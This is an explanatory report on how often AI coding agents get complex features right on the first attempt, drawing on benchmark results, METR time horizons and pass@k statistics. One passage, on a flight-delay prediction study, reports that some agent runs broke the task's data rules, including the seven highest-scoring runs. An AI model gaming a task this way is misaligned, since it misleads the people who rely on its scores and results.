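# Coding agents and complex features: how often the first attempt works, and how that is judged

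## What counts as getting a feature right on the first attempt?

A coding agent is an AI model with software that lets it read and edit files, run commands and work through a programming task by itself. A developer gives it a request in ordinary language and gets back a finished change to a software project. Agents now write much of the code that people keep. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to logging. In 41% of those sessions, the agent wrote virtually all of the code that went into the project.

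How often an agent gets a complex feature right on the first attempt depends on what "first attempt" and "right" mean, and both terms have several meanings in published figures. To see the differences, suppose a web application lets readers comment on articles, and its operator asks an agent to add a feature that exports the comments as a CSV (comma-separated values) file. This is a plain-text table with one row per line and commas between the columns, which any spreadsheet program can open.

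### From request to handover

The application's code is stored in a repository, which the code-hosting platform GitHub defines in *About repositories* as a place to store code, files and each file's revision history. Contributors usually work on a branch, a parallel version of the repository, and then open a pull request, a proposal to merge the branch into the main version. GitHub's *About pull requests* explains that collaborators can comment on a pull request line by line and run automated checks against it before anyone merges it. A maintainer, a person responsible for the project, decides whether to merge it.

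Many of the automated checks are tests, which are small programs that run part of the software and compare the result with an expected one. A test for the export might create two comments, request the file and check that both appear in it.

*How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, describes a session as a loop of gathering context, taking action and verifying results. For the export, the agent would search the repository for the code that stores comments and for any existing download it could imitate. It would then plan the change, write the code and run the project's tests. If a test failed, it would read the error message, edit the code and run the tests again. Baumann and colleagues found a similar pattern in real sessions, where agents typically start by reading and searching, then move on to edits and build commands. The harness is the software around the model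 that supplies these tools and manages the model's input. The same model can score differently in different harnesses.

The session ends when the agent stops. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, Claude stops when it judges that it has completed the task or needs more context. In the guide's example, the user asks for a like button, Claude hands back "something it believes works", and the user checks it. On GitHub, the Copilot agent can hand over its work by pushing changes to a pull request and adding the user as a reviewer.

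### How a feature differs from a bug fix

*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature request as a request for new or changed functionality. A bug fix corrects existing behaviour, and many of the best-known scores for coding agents come from bug fixes. SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, takes its tasks from problems that people reported on GitHub, and SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that human annotators screened. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) classifies 87% of that subset as bug fixes and 9% as feature requests. The annotators expected an experienced engineer to finish about nine in ten of the tasks within an hour.

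Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of features instead, *FeatureBench*, and compared its average task with SWE-bench's. In the table, the reference solution is the human-approved change that a benchmark task is built around.

| Average per task | SWE-bench | FeatureBench |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the request | 195 | 4,818 |
| Lines in the reference solution | 33 | 790 |
| Files in the reference solution | 1.7 | 15.7 |
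| Functions in the reference solution | 3 | 29 |
| Checks that must go from failing to passing | 9 | 63 |

Part of this gap exists because Zhou and colleagues included only tasks that require writing more than 100 lines. Other feature benchmarks are in between. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) splits features into successive stages, and the median stage changes 426 lines of source code. The CSV export would probably fall towards the lower end of this range.

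Features also differ from bug fixes in how they connect to existing code, which is harder to measure than size but perhaps more important. Someone fixing a bug has to find the faulty code but can usually leave the surrounding design alone, whereas a feature has to connect to that design at several points. *CodeSpec* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "functional chain" for the sequence of code units that leads from a feature's entry point to the behaviour a user can observe. For the export, the chain might start with a button on the moderation page, continue through a permission check, a database query and the conversion to CSV, and end with the download. If the agent omits the permission check, the rest of the code still works, but any visitor can download every comment.

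The operator mentions none of these links in the request, and most of them allow more than one sensible design. The file could arrive at once, or a background job could prepare it and email a link to it. Benchmarks that rely on automatic tests have to settle many such choices in advance. The FeatureBench requests specify function names, inputs, outputs and import paths, because a sound solution under a different name would otherwise fail the tests. When Zhou and colleagues removed these details from 30 tasks, GPT-5.1-Codex, a model from late 2025, solved five tasks instead of six, and Gemini 3 Pro solved one instead of three. These numbers are very small, and mismatched names alone may explain some of the drop. Still, success on the full requests shows that an agent can build to a detailed specification, which the operator of the comment site has not written.

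Few users write a detailed request. Kim and colleagues compared 718 opening requests from real sessions with the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and its harder successor, SWE-bench Pro. Users stated the problem and little else in 88% of the real requests, compared with 7% of the benchmark tasks. When the researchers cut 381 benchmark tasks down to that sparse form, the success rate of seven models fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points. The drop was about 4 points for features and 9 for bug fixes, probably because a bare feature request still includes what the user wants, while a bare bug report often omits what should happen instead. Including the motive behind a feature request raised success by up to 7 points. For example, an export for a legal archive needs deleted comments and exact times, while one for a marketing team needs article titles and should perhaps leave out email addresses.

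Other requirements become clear only after the user sees a result. At the technology company Tencent, users followed up in 43.5% of 8,728 programming episodes. Of the first follow-ups in those episodes, 30.1% added a constraint, 19.7% clarified a requirement and 17.9% extended the functionality, according to the FeatureArc paper. A model assigned these labels. The episodes covered all kinds of work, so the shares may differ for complex features.

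### Three meanings of "first attempt"

In the narrowest sense, a first attempt is a single generated answer. The model writes the code for the export in one go, and neither the model nor anyone else runs it before grading. This is a reasonable way to test a model on one short function, but it suits features badly because building them involves designing, running and fixing code along the way.

The phrase "one shot" now more often refers to one autonomous session. In Anthropic's *Behind the model launch*, Ben Lafferty, an engineer at the e-commerce company Shopify, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had moved most of a large library to another programming language "in one shot while validating against the original test set". The agent was checking its work throughout, so "one shot" meant that it handed over the result once, however many tries at the code it made first. Reviews can use the phrase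 even more loosely. Every's *Vibe Check*, a June 2026 review of Claude Fable 5, attributes each of three big projects to a "one-shot prompt", which counts the user's messages and doesn't show how often the agent ran and repaired its own code.

Studies of pull requests use a third meaning, a first submission that a maintainer merges unchanged. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 567 pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code between February and April 2025. Maintainers merged 83.8% of them, and 54.9% of those merged needed no revision, so about 46% of all submissions were merged unchanged. The figure was about 53% for a matched set that the same developers made without the agent. The models used are now well out of date, but the measure has problems that newer models will not fix. A developer may have corrected the agent many times before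 opening the pull request, and a change can be merged untouched because nobody looked at it closely.

Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, examined 364 merged pull requests from five agents. Reviewers visibly gave feedback or made their own changes on 15.4% of them, while 79.1% showed no such exchange. The absence of a visible exchange is hard to interpret. Rejections are no easier to interpret, because only 35.7% of the 353 rejected pull requests showed a clear failure by the agent. The rest were rejected because of duplication, inactivity or similar causes, or for no visible reason.

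From here on, "first attempt" means one autonomous session from request to handover, in which the agent may test and revise its own work but gets no human correction. Any figure based on a different definition is labeled. This definition is a convention for measurement, and everyday work with agents differs from it. In the sessions Baumann and colleagues studied, users corrected the agent, reported a failure or interrupted it in about half of all turns. Anthropic tells users to expect this: "When the first attempt isn't right, you don't start over. You iterate."

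### Four levels of delegation

When a user makes a second request, it matters how much they reveal about the result of the first. Wang and colleagues distinguish four levels of such disclosure in FeatureArc. Suppose the export breaks whenever a comment contains a line break, and the operator next asks for a date filter.

- **L1:** the user explains how to fix the failure. The operator tells the agent to put quotation marks around any comment that contains a line break.
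- **L2:** the user points out the failing behaviour. The operator reports that comments with line breaks spill over into extra rows.
- **L3:** the user reveals only whether the work passed. The operator reports that the export failed.
- **L4:** the user gives the next specification and is silent about earlier work. The operator asks for the date filter.

At L4 the agent has to find the broken rows itself, or it will build the filter on top of them. FeatureArc tests agents at this level, and they complete whole features far less often than they complete first stages. For a single request, the four levels are the same because there is no earlier work to comment on.

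### Three standards of "right"

The easiest standard to apply is that the tests pass. Benchmarks normally grade with hidden tests, which the agent cannot see while it works. Some of these tests check the new behaviour, and others check that nothing else broke. If the hidden test for the export uses two short comments without punctuation, an agent can pass it by joining the fields with commas. A comment that contains a comma, such as "Great post, thanks", will then shift the rest of its row one column to the right.

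A more demanding standard is that the feature does what the user meant. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, express the gap between the two as a relation between sets of behaviour:

B(T) ⊆ B(P) ⊆ B(G)

Here B(T) is the behaviour that the tests check, B(P) is the behaviour that the request requires, and B(G) is everything the reference solution does, including incidental choices that another programmer could have made differently. B(P) includes requirements implied by the request and by the project's documented behaviour. A solution that passes the tests can still violate requirements that they don't check. Yao and colleagues looked for such violations with new tests, keeping only those that the reference solution also passed. Of 4,487 solutions that five benchmarks had accepted, 1,545 (34.4%) violated a requirement of their task.

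Even B(P) is narrower than what the user meant. An auditor can fairly hold the agent to the rule that only moderators may see hidden comments, because that rule follows from the existing application. But the agent couldn't have inferred the operator's unspoken wish for article titles from anything it could read. It could have asked, but Baumann and colleagues found that agents rarely ask for clarification.

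The last standard is that the code itself must be fit to keep. An export feature can produce a perfect file and still be badly designed, meaning that its code is poorly structured or fits poorly into the project. For example, the agent may have copied the moderators' permission rule into a new file instead of calling the function that already contains it. Tests of the current output won't reveal the copy, but a maintainer might well object to it and so not consider the change mergeable, that is, good enough to accept as it stands. Of the Claude Code pull requests that people revised in Watanabe and colleagues' study, 47.7% needed bug fixes, but 27.1% needed restructuring and 23.4% needed style changes.

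Merging doesn't show that a feature was right either. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, traced agents' merged pull requests from the first seven months of 2025 and found that 4.5% received a verified fix within 30 days. The odds of such a fix were 1.62 times those for human pull requests in the same repositories over the same period. Both the rate and the gap are modest, but a 30-day window catches only the faults that somebody notices quickly. It could miss the copied permission rule, for example, which would do no harm until the operator changed the original and the export kept applying the old version.

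## How often do agents now succeed, and on what size of feature?

Published success rates for coding agents in 2026 range from about 10% to almost 90%. Model age and task size explain much of that spread. A less obvious cause is how much the agent could learn from the grader while working, which headline figures usually leave out.

### From small fixes to features

SWE-bench has the longest record. When Jimenez and colleagues released it in 2023, the best model they tested, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. According to Zhou and colleagues, success later rose from below 10% to over 70% within a year, and Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, reached 74.4%. The test conditions also changed over that period. Claude 2 was given a few retrieved files and wrote a single answer, whereas later agents could search the repository and run code, and their scores usually come from Verified, a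 screened subset of the tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, from 2025, the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Both benchmarks contain some faulty tests, and SWE-bench consists mostly of small bug fixes.

For FeatureBench, Zhou and colleagues made larger tasks by removing features from finished software. They start with a Python project and one of its test files, which typically covers one feature. A program runs that file along with five others and records which functions the tests call. A language model then picks out the functions that belong to the feature. Starting from these functions, the program follows the calls and removes the code that the other five files never used. The stripped project must still pass the tests for its other features and fail those for the missing one, and restoring the removed code must make every test pass.

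On the comment site, this method would remove the code that converts comments to CSV. It would probably keep the permission check, because the moderation page also uses it. The method also builds the request from the removed code, using its function signatures and built-in documentation as the specification. A language model writes any missing documentation. A person spends about three minutes per repository on installation commands, and the rest is automatic.

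The first version has 200 tasks from 24 repositories, split into two levels of difficulty. At the first level, the agent extends an existing project, for example by making Transformers, a widely used library for language models, work with the Qwen3 model. At the second, it builds the functionality from scratch, as with FlashAttention, a fast routine for a central calculation in such models. The first level may be easier than adding a truly new feature, because developers wrote the surrounding code to work with the missing part.

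Even so, the agents completed few of these tasks. The results, from early 2026, cover all 200:

| Model | Harness | Tasks solved | Average share of new-behaviour tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | Codex | 12.5% | 41.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | 11.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | OpenHands | 10.5% | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | OpenHands | 5.5% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini CLI | 5.0% | 32.4% |
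| Qwen3-Coder | OpenHands | 3.5% | 24.6% |

The best agents usually got a feature only partly working. They passed more than 40% of the tests for the new behaviour but finished only about one feature in eight or nine. The models' ranking is less informative because Gemini 3 Pro ran with low reasoning effort (a setting for how much a model thinks) and GPT-5.1-Codex with medium.

All of these models are from 2025, and scores like these go out of date quickly. Claude Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5 (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*), yet the success rate on SWE-AGI, a benchmark of larger programs, rose from 45.5% to 68.2% between the two. The 11.0% on FeatureBench is therefore a poor guide to what agents can do at the end of 2026.

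### Whole programs, with help from the grader

Three benchmarks set tasks larger or harder than most features: *ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), *SWE-AGI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). In all three, the agent gets feedback from the grader before it settles on a final version.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Result | Feedback along the way |
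|---|---|---|---|
| ProjDevBench, February 2026 | 20 projects, about ten source files each | 27.38% accepted, across six agents with models from 2025 | 2 to 18 submissions per project, each answered with the kind of failure |
| SWE-AGI, February 2026 | 22 systems of 1,000 to 10,000 lines | GPT-5.3-Codex solved 19 (86.4%), Claude Opus 4.6 solved 15 (68.2%) | A tenth of the tests to run freely, and pass or fail on each submission |
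| FrontierCS 2, October 2026 | 48 tasks, nearly all research systems with their main contribution removed | Claude Opus 5.5 passed 28 (58%) | A development score for every patch submitted within five hours |

The ProjDevBench projects come from a website that grades undergraduates' programming coursework. The site compiles each program, runs it against tests and enforces limits on time and memory. An agent that fails learns whether its program crashed, gave a wrong answer or ran too slowly. Wrong answers made up 42% of the failures, and exceeded time limits made up 14%. Sessions with more back-and-forth tended to have worse results, and Lu and colleagues suggest that agents struggle to turn long debugging into progress. Hard projects also take longer, though, so project difficulty could also explain the correlation.

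SWE-AGI reported much higher scores in the same month, probably in large part because it tested newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the main models in ProjDevBench, solved at most two of the six easiest SWE-AGI tasks, while GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 solved all six. But GPT-5.3-Codex's success rate fell sharply on the eight hard tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 failed even some of the medium ones.

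The SWE-AGI tasks also come with unusually complete instructions. Each includes the official specification for a standard piece of software, such as a parser for the C programming language or a decoder for ZIP files, along with fixed function names and types. The agent has to write the software in MoonBit, a young language with few existing programs to copy from. Zhang and colleagues estimate that an experienced developer would need weeks or months to build one of these systems.

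However, the agent could revise and resubmit its program each time it learned that the hidden tests had failed, so 86.4% is not a first-attempt rate in the sense used here. The share of tasks that agents solved with their first submission can only be equal or lower. This setup resembles level L3 of FeatureArc's scale, where the user reveals only whether the work passed, except that here the feedback is automated. An agent working on the comment export would not have that feedback.

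FrontierCS 2 gives more detailed feedback but has a stricter standard for success. Mang and colleagues take the code that researchers published with a paper, delete the part that implements the paper's main idea and ask the agent to replace it with something better. In one task, from a system for generating video, the new code has to take at most 96% as long as the original to run while keeping image quality within narrow margins. After each patch, the judge returns a score and the number of development workloads that met each threshold. The agent then chooses a final patch, which the judge grades on workloads the agent has never seen. The patch has to meet the threshold for every measure on every workload.

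Claude Opus 5.5 was the only one of 12 agents to pass more than half of the tasks, and no agent passed 16 of them. Each agent ran each task once. A failure here often means something different from a failure on FeatureBench, because a patch that works perfectly still fails if it is no faster than the researchers' own code. Some of the passing solutions were inventive. On a system for looking up database entries privately, Muse Wonder 1.0 replaced a long list of values in each reply with two checksums, which shrank the lookup far more than any other passing solution did. Mang and colleagues noticed the idea only when they read the patches, because GPT-6.1 Sol had scored slightly higher with a much smaller saving.

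### Human working time as a common scale

Scores of 58% on one benchmark and 86% on another can't be compared directly when the tasks differ this much. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead measures how long its tasks take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model should succeed half the time. The horizon doesn't measure the agent's own working time, which is typically several times shorter than a person's on the tasks the agent completes.

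To find the horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it uses estimates instead. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and reported that horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. The longest was about an hour in March 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours in late 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November 2026. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's new,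 harder tasks with checkable answers.

These hour estimates are rough. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the old task set had few tasks hard enough to test it. Cotra, who works at METR, counts 19 tasks in that set that were estimated to take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once but only four reliably. METR (2026) describes errors of about a factor of two in either direction as normal even for earlier models.

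The growth rate of the time horizons is more certain than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reworked the estimates to allow for failed human attempts and uncertain human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The trend could still change if METR used stronger professionals for the harder tasks, which has not been tested.

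Predicting whether an agent can build a particular feature also depends on whose working time is used as the estimate. METR's professionals see the code for the first time, as a new contractor would. If the comment site's own developer could build the export in two hours, a newcomer might need a day, and the newcomer's time is the one to compare with METR's horizon.

### Why the 80% horizon is much shorter

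A 50% success rate is a low standard for work that somebody intends to keep. METR also reports the task length at which a model should succeed 80% of the time, which is far shorter. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5, released in August 2025, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%.

The gap follows from the gentle slope of the curve. METR's method assumes that the odds of success fall by a constant proportion each time the human time doubles:

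ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × log₂(H / t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, H is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. At 80%, the odds are four to one, so the left side is ln 4, or about 1.39. Putting in GPT-5's two horizons gives a β of about 0.57, which means that each doubling of task length cuts the odds by a little over 40%. The curve then predicts these success rates:

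| Human time for the task | Predicted success, GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 50 minutes | 69% |
| 1 hour 40 minutes | 56% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours 34 minutes | 36% |

If an agent's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, it fails fairly often on tasks well below its 50% horizon and succeeds fairly often on tasks well above it. METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. If GPT-5's ratio between the two still held, an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of about five hours.

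The curve is a simplification, particularly for short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of task length adds the same difficulty. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-5's 80% horizon falls within this 2-to-30-minute range, where a small change in the measured success rate can move the horizon a long way.

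A 50% chance of success can be an average over tasks with very different odds. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. For a developer with one feature in mind, the kind of task may matter more than how long it takes.

### Less tidy work

Most of METR's tasks are designed to be self-contained and to have success criteria that a program can check. METR warns that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. The November update added some messier tasks. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another,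 models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Training is a likely reason for the difference. Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens the behaviour that led to good results. This works best when a computer can quickly check the result. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking is easy and laboratories have deliberately sought improvement. But some parts of programming are hard to check automatically. A test can check the contents of the exported file in a second, but whether the export code is in a sensible place may become clear only months later, when somebody needs to change it.

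AI laboratories have also published figures on how well agents do in the laboratories' own daily work. These companies sell the agents, but not all the results they report are flattering. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also reported that its researchers' agents were succeeding more often at increasingly complex tasks.

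According to OpenAI's November figures, reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They completed 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks on inference, the process of running a finished model. A system that can complete a task lasting days may therefore still fail more than half of those lasting a few hours. The inference result is more relevant to complex features because inference coding is demanding work on a large existing system.

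In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that METR's horizons greatly overstate what agents do in practice, comparing internal results from OpenAI and Google with estimates of what the same models would score on METR's scale. At 80% success, those estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. In another comparison, an estimate of 26.7 hours is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes.

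These ratios probably exaggerate the gap. The 26.7 hours is extrapolated from a general index of AI capability, and it is almost as long as the best horizon METR measured in November at only 50% success. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. But if we replace the 26.7 hours with the rough five-hour figure from GPT-5's ratio, the gap is still about 25 times. Some shortfall on real work is hard to dispute. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's capability index, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

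### What the successes have in common

The most impressive results tend to come from jobs where somebody had already written down what the program should do. Cotra mentions a web browser, a C compiler and the port of a large game, each of which would take people weeks or months. The agents' results were imperfect but better than one would expect from their measured horizons. In March 2026, when Opus 4.6's horizon was about 12 hours, Cotra judged that agents could already do more than 100 hours of work on extremely well-specified software. The Shopify engineer's "one shot" translation of a library was similar because the old version defined the right behaviour and came with tests.

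A detailed specification also makes a big job easier to divide. Cotra argues that month-long projects usually split into parts that different people can work on, while a one-hour debugging task hardly splits at all. An eight-hour task is in between. Its parts are recognisable but keep affecting one another, as when the rules of a small game depend on how the game draws its graphics. Many complex features are probably of this middle size. A compiler's published standard separates its parts in advance, whereas a feature has to fit into connections that exist only in the project's code.

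The comment export contains both kinds of work. The CSV format has a written standard that specifies how to handle a comma or line break inside a field, and one of SWE-AGI's tasks is a CSV system. An agent can implement the formatting from the standard and test it against examples. But the standard and examples don't cover who may download hidden comments or whether a large export should run in the background.

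It is less clear how much the specification itself contributes. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, sparser requests lowered success on features only slightly, but those features were mostly small changes, and the agents could still run code to find some of their mistakes. Being able to check the result may therefore matter at least as much as the wording of the request, but the comparisons above can't separate the two. The SWE-AGI systems had the most detailed specifications and also gave agents the most direct way to check whether they had finished. Benchmarks tend to use such tasks because an automatic grader needs a precise account of the right answer. Benchmark success rates therefore apply best to features that a developer can describe and test in the same way.

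## How much does the success rate depend on the run, the settings and the way of counting?

The published success rate for a feature, even a well-specified one, depends on how many runs the evaluators made, which settings they chose and how they counted a feature that almost worked. If the operator of the comment site sends the same export request to the same agent twice, the first run may produce a working feature and the second a broken one.

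### One run or several

Researchers use three measures. Pass@1 is the probability that a single run succeeds, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k, the strictest, is the probability that all k runs succeed. "All-runs success" is a clearer name for pass^k.

Suppose an agent gets the export right in 80% of runs, and the runs are independent. Over five runs, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.97% (1 − 0.2⁵), and the chance that all five succeed is 33% (0.8⁵). For an operator who delegates the export once and keeps the result, the relevant figure is pass@1, which is 80%.

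The 99.97% is useful only to someone who can tell which of the five versions works. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, studied a task where this is easy. Agents had to improve a program that predicts flight delays and could score each version on a set of past flights. Keeping the best of three attempts raised the typical improvement over the starting program by about a third. However, ten of the 312 runs had broken the task's rules about data, including the seven with the highest scores, so the researchers had to exclude those ten before choosing. The comment site has no such score, so its operator would have to review five exports by hand.

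Evaluators don't know an agent's true success probability, so they estimate these measures from repeated runs. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs on a task, the estimates for that task are:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

all-runs success = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The first formula is one minus the share of groups of k runs that contain only failures. With eight successes in ten runs and k = 2, there are 45 possible pairs of runs. One pair consists of two failures and 28 consist of two successes, so pass@2 is 44/45, or 98%, and all-runs success is 28/45, or 62%. A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

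*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) applied these formulas to SWE-bench Verified, running each agent ten times on all 500 tasks. The table compares its results for two open-weight models from 2025 with the values expected from the same pass@1 if every task were equally hard.

| | pass@1 | pass@5 | All five succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, measured | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
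| DeepSWE-preview, if tasks were equally hard | 34.4% | 87.9% | 0.5% |
| Devstral-2, measured | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| Devstral-2, if tasks were equally hard | 63.5% | 99.4% | 10.3% |

The measured figures are much closer together because the odds of success differ widely from task to task, as they did for GPT-5 on METR's tasks. In *AgentLens* (2026), a mid-range model attempted 32 test scenarios five times each. It always passed 15, never passed one and had mixed results on the other 16, which are the only ones where retrying helps.

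### Why identical runs differ

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually picking each at random from the likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model should always pick the most likely token, but rounding errors and the way servers group requests still change the output. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web development, the same model ran 980 tasks twice at temperature zero, and 113 of them passed in one run and failed in the other. Users can't lower the temperature on many current models.

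A tiny difference early in a run can decide whether the agent succeeds. Bjarnason and colleagues traced one case in which the agent had to add a method to Django, a framework for building websites. Two runs began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the first run, the agent searched a single file whose location it had assumed, put the new method in the wrong place and broke the file's syntax. In the second, it searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task. Runs generally diverged within the first 1% of their length. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to vary more, because an early difference has more steps in which to grow, but they tested only SWE-bench's short tasks.

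### When every requirement has to work

A complex feature has many requirements, and it is wrong if it fails any of them. Suppose the export has 14 requirements, including correct quotation marks, the permission check and the right time zone, and the agent meets each one in 97% of runs. If the failures are independent, only 0.97¹⁴, or 65%, of runs meet all 14. For 90% of runs to do so, the agent would have to meet each requirement more than 99% of the time.

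One cause can break several requirements, so real failures are not independent. If the application doesn't start, nothing works. If the agent misunderstands how the site marks hidden comments, both the permission check and the number of exported rows may be wrong. Failures also cluster in hard tasks. For a given average, clustering produces more perfect runs than the formula predicts.

In *GameASG-Bench*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked nine agents to build 47 browser games from written specifications. Each game had to include a small control interface so that the same tests could set up a given situation in any agent's version. Some checks search the source code for required patterns, and others play the game in a browser. To count as a strict success, a game must pass every source check, as well as every browser check for launching and for its core requirements.

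The best agent, GPT-6 Astra in the Codex harness, passed an average of 93.2% of the browser checks per game but strictly succeeded on only 26 of the 47 games (55.3%). An average game has about seven source checks and 13 or 14 required browser checks. If failures on these checks were independent, Astra's pass rates would predict about 17 successes. For MiniMax-M3, the weakest agent, the same calculation predicts less than one success, but it had seven.

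A game that passes 93% of its checks still fails under strict success, and the remaining 7% can matter a great deal. In Astra's version of *Diner Dasher*, the player should serve customers by dragging with the mouse or a finger. The game passed every source check and launched properly, but dragging did nothing. Some of the 21 strict failures may be less serious, because seven of Astra's 47 games failed at least one source check, and a missing text pattern is weak evidence of how a game plays.

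The two ways of counting can also rank agents differently. GPT-5.6 Sol passed slightly more browser checks on average than Claude Opus 5 but completed fewer games, 21 against 24. The choice of which games to include can matter even more, as the results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash under three limits on the number of turns (steps in the agent's loop) show:

| Turn limit | Games that reached evaluation | Strict successes | Share of all 47 games | Share of evaluated games |
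|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 7 | 14.9% | 70.0% |
| 60 | 32 | 13 | 27.7% | 40.6% |
| 120 | 47 | 18 | 38.3% | 38.3% |

The relevant success rate is the share of all 47 games, because an unfinished session is also a failure for somebody who delegates a feature. Counting only the finished games makes the agent seem to do best when it has the least time, probably because with 30 turns it finished mainly the easier games.

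### One application, built 90 times

Benchmarks usually set many tasks and run each a few times at most. For *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation*, Mehta (2026) instead had agents build one web application 90 times from the same detailed specification. The application is a retrospective board, where a team posts cards about how a project went. Users can drag cards between columns, comment on them, see one another's changes immediately and export to CSV.

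A human evaluator checked each version against 14 criteria. Each criterion earned three points if the agent met it on the first try, two if the agent met it after one message describing the error, and one if the agent never met it. Meeting every criterion on the first try therefore earned 42 points.

The point totals barely separated the leading models. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 40.7 and Opus 4.7 averaged 41.3, because a failure that the agent later repaired cost only one point. First-try results varied much more. For Opus 4.7, Mehta ran eight configurations six times each, and these are the numbers of perfect first tries:

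| Added to the basic setup | High effort | xHigh effort |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Browser-testing tool | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Full design prompt | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| One-paragraph design prompt | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

In the first three rows, which make up Mehta's main comparison, raising the reasoning effort from High to xHigh increased perfect first tries from 5 of 18 to 16 of 18 and cut corrective messages from 16 to 3. The median cost rose by only 9% to 29%, depending on the setup. With the last row, which Mehta added later, the increase in perfect first tries is smaller but still large, from 6 of 24 to 17 of 24.

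Over half of all first-try failures involved getting the application to run. The biggest problem was Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run on another machine. The Docker version failed at first in 40 of the 90 runs, often because a database module would not compile inside the package. In another 15 cases, the application didn't start properly in the local development environment. Dragging cards failed in 17 runs, while the CSV export failed in only two. It is therefore also unrealistic to assume that all 14 requirements are equally reliable, since one or two difficult ones can account for most of the failures.

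This concentration helps explain why the browser-testing tool, Playwright, was of so little use. Playwright lets an agent operate the running application and take screenshots, so it can't find a fault in an application that doesn't build. It also didn't reduce the failures that were visible in a browser. With Opus 4.6, these occurred in three of seven runs with the tool and one of seven without, though that is too few runs to show that the tool did harm. Every Claude Code run that had the tool used it, and with Opus 4.7 it raised the median cost by 42% at High effort and 68% at xHigh, mainly because the model kept rereading a session full of screenshots and tool output.

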